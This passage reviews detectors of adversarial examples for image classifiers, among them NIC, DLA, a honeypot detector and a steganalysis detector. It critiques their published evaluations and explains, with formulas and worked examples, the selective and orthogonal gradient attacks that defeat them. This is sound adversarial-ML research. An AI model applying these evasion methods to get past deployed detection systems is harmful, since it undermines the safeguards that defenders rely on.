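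They emphasise that attacks on NIC take longer and need larger changes. Making an adversarial image took about 1 second without a detector, 420 seconds with one version of NIC and 1,200 seconds with three. Twenty minutes on a desktop computer would be a nuisance for someone who needs thousands of images, but not for someone who needs one. On MNIST, the average distance for the attack on NIC is 1.4 times the 2.80 that Xu and colleagues reported for an adaptive attack on feature squeezing.

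The size of the changes is better evidence in NIC's favour. On MNIST, the average distance is slightly above the 3.81 that Carlini and Wagner considered noticeable, and Ma and colleagues report that many of the altered images were unrecognisable. If a person can't recognise an image, the attack has arguably failed. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 2.76 amounts to changing every number in the picture by about 5% of its full range. Carlini and Wagner needed a distance of only 1.1 to beat the dropout detector.

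However, these distances show only what this attack needed, and its objective seems poorly chosen. NIC accepts any image whose activations look like those of clean images, whatever their class. To get a cat classified as a dog, an attacker could therefore aim for the activations of an ordinary dog image. Ma and colleagues' attack instead tries to keep every layer's activations as they were for the cat. In the last hidden layer, this conflicts with the goal of changing the label, because identical activations there would produce the same label. An attack that lowered the support vector machines' scores, or imitated a clean image from another class, might succeed with smaller changes, but nobody seems to have published such a test on NIC.

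The experiment therefore supports the claim that NIC makes evasion harder, at least for this attack, but not that NIC is robust. Ma and colleagues likewise write on their closing slide that NIC makes attacks harder but "is still vulnerable to such adaptive attacks". They report no adaptive results for ImageNet or for the patch-like changes.

### Later tests of NIC

In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues tested their own version of NIC against attackers unaware of the detector. They added two datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The gradient attacks in the table use the classifier's parameters, and the query attacks use only its outputs.

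| Dataset | Gradient attacks, average detection | Query attacks, average detection | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 58.2% | 10.1% |
| SVHN | 85.7% | 79.8% | 10.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 10.1% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe their gradient-attack results as largely consistent with the original ones, which is true for MNIST but hard to accept for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their version of NIC caught only 43.6% of fast gradient examples with changes of 8/255, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported 100% for the fast gradient sign method. Their version also rejected more than twice as many clean images as the original, which should have made detection easier. It may be weaker than the original because Aldahdooh and colleagues did not tune the support vector machines, as NIC was too slow to train repeatedly. All their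 attacks also counted any wrong label as a success.

The perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet, across 21 attack settings, are also suspicious, and Aldahdooh and colleagues don't explain them. The false positive rate is almost exactly 10% on every dataset, the same share of training points that they allowed the final model to leave outside its boundary (ν = 0.1). If they measured the rate on the images used for fitting, it could be much higher on new ones. A boundary that fitted those images too tightly would reject nearly everything else, clean or adversarial.

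They also found that NIC required more training effort and storage, and caused more delay, than the other seven detectors they tested. NIC can run many of its checks in parallel, but it can't classify an input as adversarial or clean until it has results from every layer. Because of the training effort, they skipped a test with adversarial examples made on a substitute classifier. *AdvCheck* (2023) uses another reimplementation of NIC as a baseline for a new detector.

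As of late 2026, the only published attack designed specifically for NIC appears to be Ma and colleagues' own. The statistical indistinguishability attack from *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* would also be a good test of NIC, because it targets detectors that model the activations of clean data layer by layer. It makes many adversarial examples together and brings their activations, in all layers at once, close to the distribution for natural images. It doesn't tie each image to its original activations, so its objective avoids the conflict in Ma and colleagues' attack. The paper reports that the attack works against detectors of this general type, but this doesn't show that NIC would fail.

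Newer detectors still look for inconsistencies between layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also calibrates its detector on clean data alone, but with less computation. *NeuroTrace* (2026) records how activity passes through the network for both clean and adversarial inputs, then trains a detector on these records. It covers images and malware, but leaves attacks that target the detector itself for future work.

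## DLA: a second network that reads the dense layers

Like NIC, Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) uses the classifier's activations, but it learns from adversarial images as well as clean ones. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) run both kinds of image through the classifier, record its activations, and train a second neural network on them to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues' detector, one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner attacked, had the same basic design. DLA differs mainly in using only the dense layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer. In an image classifier, these usually come last, after the convolutional layers.

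### An idea from software testing

Programmers often judge a set of tests by how much of the code it runs. Kexin Pei and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks and called it neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines it as the percentage of units that at least one test input activates. A unit is active if its output exceeds a threshold the tester chooses. The hope was that tests with higher coverage would expose more of a network's mistakes.

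That hope has not held up well. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that high coverage does not correlate with finding more adversarial examples, and that aiming for high coverage may even lead to finding fewer.

This hardly matters for DLA, which doesn't compute coverage. Sperl and colleagues use "dense-layer neuron coverage" to mean the raw activations, with no threshold. *NCCR* (2025) is more relevant. It recorded the output of every unit for many images and found that images of the same class produce very similar outputs in the same unit. An adversarial image that the classifier labels "dog" may not produce the same activations as an ordinary dog photo, and a detector could learn to spot the difference.

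Sperl and colleagues plotted the activations of an MNIST classifier in two dimensions to look for such a difference. The clean images formed clusters that roughly matched the ten digits. Sperl revisits DLA in a doctoral thesis, *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023), and describes the adversarial examples as filling the gaps between these clusters. Examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack overlapped most with the clean images, which suggested they would be the hardest to detect.

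### Training the alarm

The defender needs the trained classifier and its training images, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Attack the classifier with full knowledge of its parameters. The defender spreads the wrong labels evenly over the classes and keeps only images that fool the classifier.
2. Run the clean and the adversarial images through the classifier. For each image, join the activations of all dense layers into one list and label the list "benign" or "adversarial".
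3. Train a second network, the alarm, to predict that label from the list.
4. In use, run the alarm alongside the classifier. If it flags an image, a human expert takes over.

The preprint's pseudocode gets the second step wrong. It fills the benign set with activations from adversarial images, and the adversarial set with activations from benign ones. An alarm trained that way would learn to flag clean images. The correct assignment, which the preprint's text describes, is

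I_benign ← ExtractInformation(D_benign, N_target)

I_adv ← ExtractInformation(D_adv, N_target)

where D stands for a set of images, I for the activations they produce, and N_target for the classifier.

The alarm has five hidden layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 units and two outputs, one for each verdict. Sperl and colleagues used this design for every image classifier they tested and trained it for ten passes through the data. They did not tune it for each case and mention that it sometimes underfitted, meaning it failed to learn even its training data well.

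DLA is much simpler to build than NIC, which uses many one-class models, but this simplicity has two drawbacks. The alarm must be trained on adversarial examples, so it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data. It also has no adjustable threshold, because it classifies each input by whichever output is larger. Xu and colleagues could set feature squeezing's false positive rate at about 5%, whereas DLA's is whatever results from training. Sperl notes that an alarm with a single output would restore the threshold.

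Because different attacks leave different traces, Sperl and colleagues recommend training one alarm for each attack. The operator then decides whether one alarm, a majority or all of them must go off before the system rejects an image.

### Near-perfect on digits, much weaker on photographs

The main tests covered two MNIST classifiers, LeNet and kerasExM, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, kerasExC and ResNet. For each classifier and attack, Sperl and colleagues made 60,000 adversarial training images on MNIST or 50,000 on CIFAR-10, plus 10,000 for testing. These numbers match those of the clean images, so about half of each test set is adversarial. The attacker in these tests doesn't know about DLA, and each alarm was tested on the same attack used to train it.

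| Attack | LeNet, F1 | kerasExM, F1 | kerasExC, F1 | kerasExC, false positives | ResNet, F1 | ResNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.847 | 19% | 0.815 | 24% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.852 | 16% | 0.832 | 24% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.843 | 17% | 0.833 | 22% |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.855 | 16% | 0.833 | 25% |
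| Carlini-Wagner | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.733 | 24% | 0.727 | 37% |

On MNIST, the alarms wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean digits. On CIFAR-10, they wrongly flagged 22% of clean images on average and missed 16% of attacks. They did worst against the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet, flagging 37% of clean images and still missing 22% of attacks. Each alarm had been trained on exactly the attack it would face. No earlier detector with that advantage raised so many false alarms in its designers' own CIFAR-10 tests, although some did when Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

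Sperl and colleagues call DLA a viable solution for real-world use on CIFAR-10. They recommend it where security matters, because it makes more false alarms than misses, and say it leaves the classifier's accuracy untouched. DLA does not change the classifier's labels, but a system that rejects a third of ordinary images gives far fewer correct answers than the classifier alone.

Sperl's thesis gives different error rates from the preprint. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet, it reports a false positive rate of 26% and a miss rate of 32%, and concludes that DLA misses attacks more often than it raises false alarms. The F1 scores match the preprint's, apart from rounding, and the new rates appear to come from the same results with the predicted and true labels swapped. On equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the preprint's rates mean that 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.37) = 68% of the flagged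 images were adversarial. The thesis gives 68% as the share of adversarial images that were flagged. The two figures agree to within about one percentage point in all ten CIFAR-10 tests.

The preprint's false positive rate of 37% is probably correct. Together with its detection rate of 78%, it implies an F1 of 0.73, which both documents report, whereas the thesis's rates imply 0.70.

### Attacks that the alarm has not seen

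A defender can't train on every future attack, so Sperl and colleagues also tested each alarm against attacks it had not been trained on. Alarms trained on the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent or DeepFool did about as well on one another's attacks as on their own, with F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the four attacks produce similar activations in the dense layers.

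The Carlini-Wagner attack looks different. The table gives the F1 score of each alarm against it.

| Alarm trained on | LeNet | kerasExM | kerasExC | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.758 | 0.700 | 0.470 | 0.446 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.434 | 0.445 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| DeepFool | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.414 | 0.469 |
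| Carlini-Wagner | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.733 | 0.727 |

On balanced data, flagging images by coin toss would give an F1 of 0.5, so the first four alarms had a worse F1 than chance on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was slightly better than chance, between 56% and 59%. Together, the two scores imply, for example, that on kerasExC the alarm trained on projected gradient descent caught about 34% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and flagged 17% of clean images.

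Alarms trained on the stronger attack, Carlini-Wagner, were better at detecting attacks they had not been trained on. They scored between 0.93 and 0.97 against the other four attacks on MNIST, and between 0.62 and 0.72 on CIFAR-10. A defender who can train on only one attack should probably choose the one that makes the smallest changes to the input.

Sperl and colleagues nevertheless concluded that DLA will most likely detect future attacks. They based this on averages, which the four similar attacks dominate. In the conference version, also titled *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2020) write that their experiments "indicate" this ability. Sperl's thesis limits the claim to unknown attacks "which follow similar approaches as current ones". But the thesis pools all six kinds of adversarial example in its test, including the kind the alarm was trained on. On kerasExC, the alarm trained on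 the fast gradient sign method scores 0.78 in this pooled test, which hides its failure against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### The combined alarm's false positives

Sperl and colleagues also trained a single alarm for each classifier on all the attacks together. For kerasExC, they report an F1 of 0.932 on a test set that mixes the attacks, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for the separate alarms, and they describe the combined approach as superior. They do not report a false positive rate for this alarm, but readers can calculate it from the accuracies they give.

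Let d be the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Against DeepFool, projected gradient descent or the basic iterative method alone, with one adversarial image for each clean one, accuracy was 0.709. The mixed test set presumably joins the five sets of adversarial images to a single set of clean ones, which makes five attacks per clean image. Accuracy there was 0.882. If d is about the same for every attack, then

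(d + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.709, so d − f = 0.418

(5d + 1 − f) / 6 = 0.882, so 5d − f = 4.292

Subtracting the first result from the second gives 4d = 3.874. The detection rate is therefore about 97% and the false positive rate about 55%.

The F1 scores provide a check that the calculation did not use. With r attacks per clean image, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2rd / (rd + f + r)

This gives 0.77 for r = 1 and 0.932 for r = 5, which both match the reported scores. The alarm did slightly worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack than against the others, and accounting for this raises the estimated false positive rate to about 57%.

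The combined alarm appears to reject more than half of all clean images. Its F1 of 0.932 looks excellent because the test set contains so few clean images. An alarm that flagged every image would score 0.909 on the same data. On balanced data, the combined alarm scored 0.771 against the fast gradient sign method, compared with 0.847 for the alarm dedicated to that attack.

In the later thesis, Sperl gives 0.77 instead of 0.932 for the mixed test on kerasExC, and 0.77 is the value a balanced test set would produce. Sperl also drops the claim of superiority and reports a slight decrease in performance, but still recommends the combined alarm for use in the field, partly because training one network takes fewer resources than training five.

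### Noise, natural mistakes, text and sound

An alarm might learn to recognise noise in general instead of attacks. To test this, Sperl and colleagues included clean images with random noise added, of the same size as the adversarial changes. The F1 score for the fast gradient sign method fell from 0.988 to 0.896 on LeNet and from 0.815 to 0.791 on ResNet. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on LeNet, it fell from 0.977 to 0.913. The alarm therefore detects something more specific than noise, although the noise does cause some errors.

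They also tried and failed to train an alarm on natural errors, meaning clean images that the classifier got wrong. They argue this shows that attacks produce activations unlike those of natural errors. The evidence is modest because the alarm was a generic network that sometimes underfitted on attacks, so it might also have missed a real but subtler pattern in natural errors.

DLA needs no image-specific processing, so Sperl and colleagues also tried it on text and speech. They attacked a classifier of positive and negative film reviews, replacing words with similar ones until the classification changed, and the alarm detected these attacks with an F1 of 0.960. For speech, they used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that makes a transcription system output the wrong text. The alarm needed a recurrent layer to handle recordings of different lengths, and its F1 was 0.820. Sperl later gives an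 F1 of 0.86, with the alarm catching every attack but also flagging a third of clean recordings.

The alarm reads dense layers, so it can't be used directly on a classifier that has none. The preprint suggests building a substitute classifier that does the same task and has dense layers. The thesis also suggests attaching dense layers to the original classifier or reading all of its hidden layers.

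### The designers' adaptive test

Sperl and colleagues reused Carlini and Wagner's published code for their adaptive test. They merged the classifier and the alarm into the function G and ran the L2 attack on G.

| | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, kerasExC |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 84.1% |
| Mean L2 distance compared with no detector | 62% higher | 5.06 instead of 0.14 |
| Gradient steps per round | 3,000 | 100 |
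| Rounds of search for c | 20 | 5 |

On MNIST the attack almost always worked. Sperl and colleagues compare their 62% increase in distance with only 10% for related defences, but 10% was Carlini and Wagner's figure for one defence, Grosse and colleagues' extra class. In the same study, the density and dropout detectors raised the distance on MNIST by 86% and 80%.

The CIFAR-10 distance of 5.06 is 36 times the distance needed without the alarm, which could mean that the detector is far stronger here or that the attacker's search stopped too early. The attacker had at most 500 gradient steps per image, compared with 60,000 on MNIST. Five rounds may also be too few to find the smallest c that works, and too high a c makes the changes larger than necessary.

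The 84.1% success rate is suspicious for another reason. This attack has no perturbation budget, so it could in principle turn a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog, which would usually be labeled "dog" without triggering the alarm. The attack therefore probably failed on the other 16% of images because its search was too weak. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) later defeated DLA with a stronger search, reducing the protected classifier's accuracy to zero.

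### The adaptive test repeated

The thesis repeats the experiment on all four classifiers with two changes. The alarm now has a single output, whose sign gives the verdict. Sperl also corrects a flaw in G, which returns the wrong verdict when all of the classifier's logits are negative. The new version reverses the sign of the alarm's output in that case:

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (s · D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ, with s = 1 if the highest logit is positive and −1 otherwise

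Here Z is the classifier's logits and D is the alarm's output. Suppose the highest logit is −10 and D is 0.5, which means the alarm flags the image. The original formula gives the extra class a score of −15, which is below −10, so G wrongly returns an ordinary label. The corrected formula gives −5, which is above −10, so G flags the image.

| Classifier | Success against DLA | Mean L2 distance, no detector | Mean L2 distance, DLA |
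|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 44.6% | 2.17 | 4.42 |
| kerasExM | 97.6% | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| kerasExC | 53.3% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| ResNet | 99.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The low success rates on LeNet and kerasExC may be due to a weaker attack rather than to DLA having become more robust since the preprint. The attack on LeNet now had only five rounds of search for c instead of 20, and took steps twenty times as large. On CIFAR-10 it had three rounds of 200 steps. Sperl chose settings that always succeeded against the unprotected classifiers, but they may not suffice against a classifier and an alarm together.

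Elsewhere in the thesis, Sperl writes that attacks without a budget "should be successful if executed correctly". By that standard, 44.6% and 53.3% suggest that the attack was unfinished. The distances are more informative. On kerasExC, the average distance for successful attacks is now 0.85, about a sixth of the preprint's 5.06. The classifier and the alarm had both changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop supports the suspicion that 5.06 came from a poor search.

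Sperl argues that the changes needed to beat DLA are clearly visible, so the attacks on it may not count as successes. This is plausible for MNIST, where the distance of 4.42 is above the 3.81 that Carlini and Wagner considered noticeable. It is less plausible for CIFAR-10, where they found changes with an average distance of 1.1 invisible. The attack on ResNet nearly always succeeded at a distance of 0.38.

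### Successors that read more than the dense layers

DLA's designers later applied the same arrangement, a main network monitored by an alarm network, to anomaly detection, the search for unusual data such as signs of fraud or network intrusion. In *A3* (Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger, 2020), the alarm network reads all the hidden layers, and the main network can be an autoencoder.

Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) returned to adversarial examples with DA3G, whose alarm takes gradients as input instead of activations. The system treats the classifier's top label as correct and computes how the loss would change with the classifier's parameters. To save computation, it uses only the parameters of the last two layers.

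The DA3G tests also included DLA, with newly trained classifiers and an alarm trained for 50 passes instead of ten. Sperl reports that this version had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. That is much better than the original F1 of 0.73 would suggest, so the first alarm was probably undertrained. The comparison did not include adaptive attackers.

DA3G also has trouble with unseen attacks. When its alarm was trained only on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples, its AUC against projected gradient descent ranged from 0.45 to 0.66 across the six classifiers tested. Adaptive attacks needed more steps than attacks on unprotected classifiers. Adaptive projected gradient descent levelled off at a 66.8% success rate on one MNIST classifier under an L-infinity budget, but it reached 100% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet under both the L2 and L-infinity budgets.

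## The 2021 attack that defeated DLA and three other detectors

DLA's designers had tested it with an attack from 2017. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues developed a better one and used it on DLA and three other detectors, all published at leading security or machine-learning conferences. Their attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and the detector but must keep changes to the image within a fixed limit. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value and each detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against all four. The CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes on one graphics card, and the ImageNet attacks took a few hours.

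### Spending the budget on a goal already met

Against a classifier on its own, projected gradient descent has only one loss to improve, and pulling the picture back is enough to enforce the budget. A detector adds a second condition, which is usually too complicated for any such simple correction. Attackers therefore tend to combine the two goals into one loss:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′), with x′ inside the budget

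L is the classifier's loss for the target label t, so lowering it makes t more likely. The term g is the detector's score, shifted so that it is negative when the detector accepts the image. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the detector's score counts relative to the classifier's loss.

The search lowers this sum wherever it can, even when one of the goals is already met. Suppose the detector's score has fallen to −5 but the classifier still correctly labels the picture "cat". Lowering the score to −6 doesn't help the attacker, and it uses up changes that could have turned "cat" into "dog". Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. If the two goals are c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0, an image has perturbation waste when one quantity is below zero by some margin and the other is still positive. This waste may make an attack fail if there is a limit on how much the image can change.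 Without a limit, the attack can compensate with larger changes, but the detector then looks harder to evade than it is.

A good choice of λ reduces the waste, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance. Given a finished adversarial example, one could work out which values of λ would have led to it, but the same λ also has to work from the start of the search, where the two gradients may be very different. In the worst case, no single value works for the whole run, so trying many values in separate runs won't help.

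Nicholas Carlini, one of Bryniarski's co-authors, had run into the tuning problem a year earlier. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a detector that plants weaknesses in a classifier to lure attackers. A λ of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46. The defence's designers had used the same loss in their own adaptive test but failed to break the detector, and Carlini could not explain why the results differed.

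### Two ways to avoid the waste

Bryniarski and colleagues do away with λ. At each step the attacker moves the image a small distance α against some direction d and pulls it back into the budget if necessary:

x′ ← Π(x′ − α · d)

Their first method, selective gradient descent, works on one loss at a time:

d = ∇L(x′) if the classifier does not yet give the label t

d = ∇g(x′) if it does

Each step is aimed at fooling the classifier until the image has the target label, and at evading the detector after that. If a step against the detector loses the target label, the next step is aimed at the classifier again. Because the method never adds the two gradients together, a large gradient can't drown out a small one.

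The steps can still work against each other. If lowering the classifier's loss raises the detector's score, the search may keep undoing its own progress. The second method, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the conflicting part from each step. Write a for the classifier's gradient ∇L(x′) and b for the detector's gradient ∇g(x′). Then

d = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) b if the classifier does not yet give the label t

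d = b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a if it does

The first line subtracts from a its component along b. The result, d, is perpendicular to b because d·b = a·b − a·b = 0. A small enough step against d therefore lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

For example, in a picture with only two pixels, suppose a = (3, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Then a·b = 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. The negative sign means a step that lowers the classifier's loss also raises the detector's score. The component of a along b is (−2/2) × (−1, 1) = (1, −1), and subtracting it from a gives d = (2, 2). The table compares this direction with three others for a step size of 0.01.

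| Direction | d | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient alone | (3, 1) | −0.100 | +0.020 |
| Orthogonal direction | (2, 2) | −0.080 | 0 |
| Formula as printed in the 2021 paper | (3.6, 1.2) | −0.120 | +0.024 |
| Carlini's formula from 2020 | (2.55, 1.45) | −0.091 | +0.011 |

The orthogonal step gives up a fifth of the progress on the classifier and in return leaves the detector's score where it was.

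The third row shows that the formula in Bryniarski and colleagues' paper is wrong, at least under the usual notation for projections. It subtracts the component of b along a instead of the component of a along b:

d = a − (a·b / ‖a‖²) a = (1 − a·b / ‖a‖²) a

This is only a multiple of a, so it points along the same line as a and removes none of the conflict. In the example, it makes the step 20% longer and raises the detector's score by 20% more. If a·b is larger than ‖a‖², the multiple is negative and the step moves away from its goal. The text beside the formula describes the result as orthogonal to the other gradient, so the formula is probably a misprint.

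Carlini had used a similar combination of alternating and orthogonal steps in 2020, also with an error in the formula. The formula divides a·b by ‖a‖ times ‖b‖ instead of by ‖b‖², so the result is orthogonal to b only if the two gradients are equally long or already orthogonal. In the example, it removes less than half of the conflict. Carlini's attack still lowered the honeypot detector's AUC from 0.46 to 0.02 within the same budget, so an attack can succeed with an imperfect correction.

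The correct orthogonal step in the first case equals a weighted sum a + λb with λ = −a·b / ‖b‖², so the attack in effect recomputes λ at every step instead of fixing it. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the method removes a component that would have helped with both goals. Its guarantee also holds only for very small steps, and can break when the attack moves the image back into the perturbation budget.

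### DLA within a fixed budget

Bryniarski and colleagues obtained DLA's code and trained models from its designers. The original alarm had no adjustable threshold, but the difference between its two outputs can serve as a score. The attack used cross-entropy, a standard training loss, for both the classifier and the alarm. Cross-entropy still has a steep slope when the alarm confidently flags an image, so it avoids the scaling problem of using the alarm's probabilities.

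Their measure of success is SR@N, the share of attacks that produce the chosen wrong label and go undetected when the detector's false positive rate is N%. They picked each target label at random from the wrong ones. The results for DLA on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Budget 0.01, SR@5 | Budget 0.01, SR@50 | Budget 8/255, SR@5 | Budget 8/255, SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 83% | 44.1% | 100% | 86.5% |
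| Orthogonal | 37.4% | 16.3% | 100% | 71.8% |

A detector that rejects inputs at random would give an SR@5 of 95% and an SR@50 of 50% against an attack that always fools the classifier. At a budget of 8/255, DLA did worse than random rejection at both false positive rates, even when it was allowed to reject half of all clean images. At the smaller budget it did somewhat better than random, but some of the attacks that failed there may have failed to fool the classifier rather than to evade DLA.

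Bryniarski and colleagues compare the 83% with a success rate of at most 13% in DLA's original evaluation. The 13% is very unlikely to come from Sperl and colleagues' adaptive test on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time with no limit on how much it could change the images. The lower figure presumably describes attackers who didn't try to evade the detector, so the jump from 13% to 83% reflects both a better search and an attacker who knows about the detector.

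The sizes of the changes make a better comparison. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 limits the L2 distance to about 1.74. The average distance in Sperl and colleagues' adaptive test was 5.06, almost three times that limit, assuming that both teams scaled pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.55, and 83% of the selective attacks still succeeded. The two teams may have attacked different CIFAR-10 classifiers, but a difference this large is further evidence that the 5.06 came from a poor search.

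Bryniarski and colleagues sent the adversarial images to DLA's designers, who confirmed the result. The attack therefore did not depend on an error in the attackers' copy of the defence.

### Three other detectors

The table gives the results for the other three detectors. The second column lists the success rate Bryniarski and colleagues take from each detector's original evaluation.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Attack | Budget 0.01, SR@5 | Budget 0.01, SR@50 | Budget 8/255, SR@5 | Budget 8/255, SR@50 |
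|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | Selective | 99.8% | 50.5% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Honeypot | 2% | Orthogonal | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | Selective | 91.1% | 49.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | Orthogonal | 93.1% | 76.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Orthogonal | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

**The honeypot detector.** In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) deliberately add weaknesses to a classifier, called trapdoors, that are easier for an attacker's search to find than its existing ones. For each label, the defender chooses a faint pattern, such as five small squares, and trains the classifier to give that label to any image containing it. The defender then records the average activations the pattern causes just before the final probabilities. An adversarial example that exploits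 the trapdoor should produce similar activations, so the detector rejects any image whose activations point in nearly the same direction as the recorded ones. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of examples from each of six attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

Shan and colleagues prove that an adversarial example resembling a trapdoored image will very probably fool the classifier, but they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show that attackers must produce such examples. Their basic threat model also assumes the attacker has no access to the detector. After the conference had accepted the paper, Carlini offered to test the defence and devised an attack that avoids the recorded activations, which succeeded nearly 90% of the time on MNIST. Keeping the recorded activations secret didn't solve the problem, because an attacker can estimate them by averaging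 the activations of ordinary adversarial examples.

In response, Shan and colleagues had the detector compare only a random sample of units. Using 5% of them cut the success rate on MNIST to about 40%. Bryniarski and colleagues' orthogonal attack succeeded every time against a version with this kind of randomisation, at a 5% false positive rate, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector. The text of the attack paper also gives a success rate above 99.9% at a 50% false positive rate, but its results table gives 92% and 93%. The detector that Bryniarski and colleagues describe leaves out the same units when it records the trapdoor and when it checks an image. It is less clear how well the attack would work if the defender kept changing the sample, as Shan and colleagues suggest doing.

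**The sensitivity inconsistency detector.** *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) is based on the idea that adversarial examples tend to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes. Shifting the boundary slightly is therefore likely to change the label of an adversarial example, but not that of an ordinary image. To shift the boundary, the defender adds a second classifier with the same structure that first applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse shapes from its fine detail. The detector then compares the two classifiers' predictions for each class. This is close to feature squeezing, but it uses a second network instead of running the same one twice.

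The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.95 against every attack they tried, and their detector improved most on earlier ones when the changes were small. But both attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time with a perturbation limit of only 0.01. At 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded 98.4% of the time even when the detector rejected half of all clean images. An attacker with access to both classifiers can directly reduce the disagreement between them, as earlier attacks on feature squeezing reduced the disagreement between its predictions.

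**The steganalysis detector.** Steganography hides messages in pictures by changing pixel values slightly, and steganalysis looks for traces of such changes. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies steganalysis to adversarial examples. One set of features, called SPAM, uses the differences between neighbouring pixels. It keeps differences from −3 to 3 and estimates how likely each one is after each possible pair of earlier differences, which gives 7³ = 343 numbers. SPAM averages these numbers once over the horizontal and vertical directions and once over the diagonal ones, for a total of 686 features. A second set has 34,671 features. An ensemble of simple linear classifiers then decides whether the image is adversarial.

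The preprint states that attackers can't directly repeat their attack on this detector because it isn't a neural network. In the conference version, which has the same title, Liu and colleagues (2019) claim only that this is hard. Bryniarski and colleagues got around the difficulty by replacing the step that counts pixel differences with a version that has usable gradients.

Bryniarski and colleagues also changed the detector. The designers' MATLAB code was awkward to use, so they rewrote the method and replaced the linear ensemble with a three-layer neural network. They left out the richer feature set, arguing that it rests on the same principle and adds little. Their description of SPAM also uses pairs of differences instead of triples, which would give 98 numbers instead of 686. The test therefore shows that a neural network using features of this kind is easy to fool, but not that the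 same images would fool the original ensemble. Trying the images on that ensemble would have been a fairer test of the designers' claim.

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the rewritten detector on ImageNet, because Liu and colleagues thought smaller images had too few pixels for reliable statistics. The detector could process only one image per second, so Bryniarski's team ran only the orthogonal attack. They found it hard to push an image's score below that of the clean original, and the AUC was almost exactly 0.5. SR@50 was only 54% at the smaller budget because the detector gave adversarial images about the same scores as clean ones, so a threshold that rejects half of all clean images also rejects about half of the adversarial ones.

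### Later use of the attack

The 2022 conference version of the attack paper calls the two methods Selective and Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) described both as state-of-the-art adaptive attacks and noted that researchers had tested only a few detectors with them. They used both attacks to train and test more robust detectors.

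Lapid and colleagues' formulas differ from the ones above in two ways. Their formula for the orthogonal attack repeats the misprint, so anyone who implements either paper's formula literally gets a rescaled ordinary gradient. Their selective attack includes the classifier's loss only while the classifier still labels the image correctly, and the detector's loss only while the detector still flags it. When both conditions hold, it adds the two losses, whereas the original would work on the classifier alone. The attack therefore doesn't use steps on a goal it has already met, but when it adds the losses, a much larger gradient from one can again outweigh the other's.

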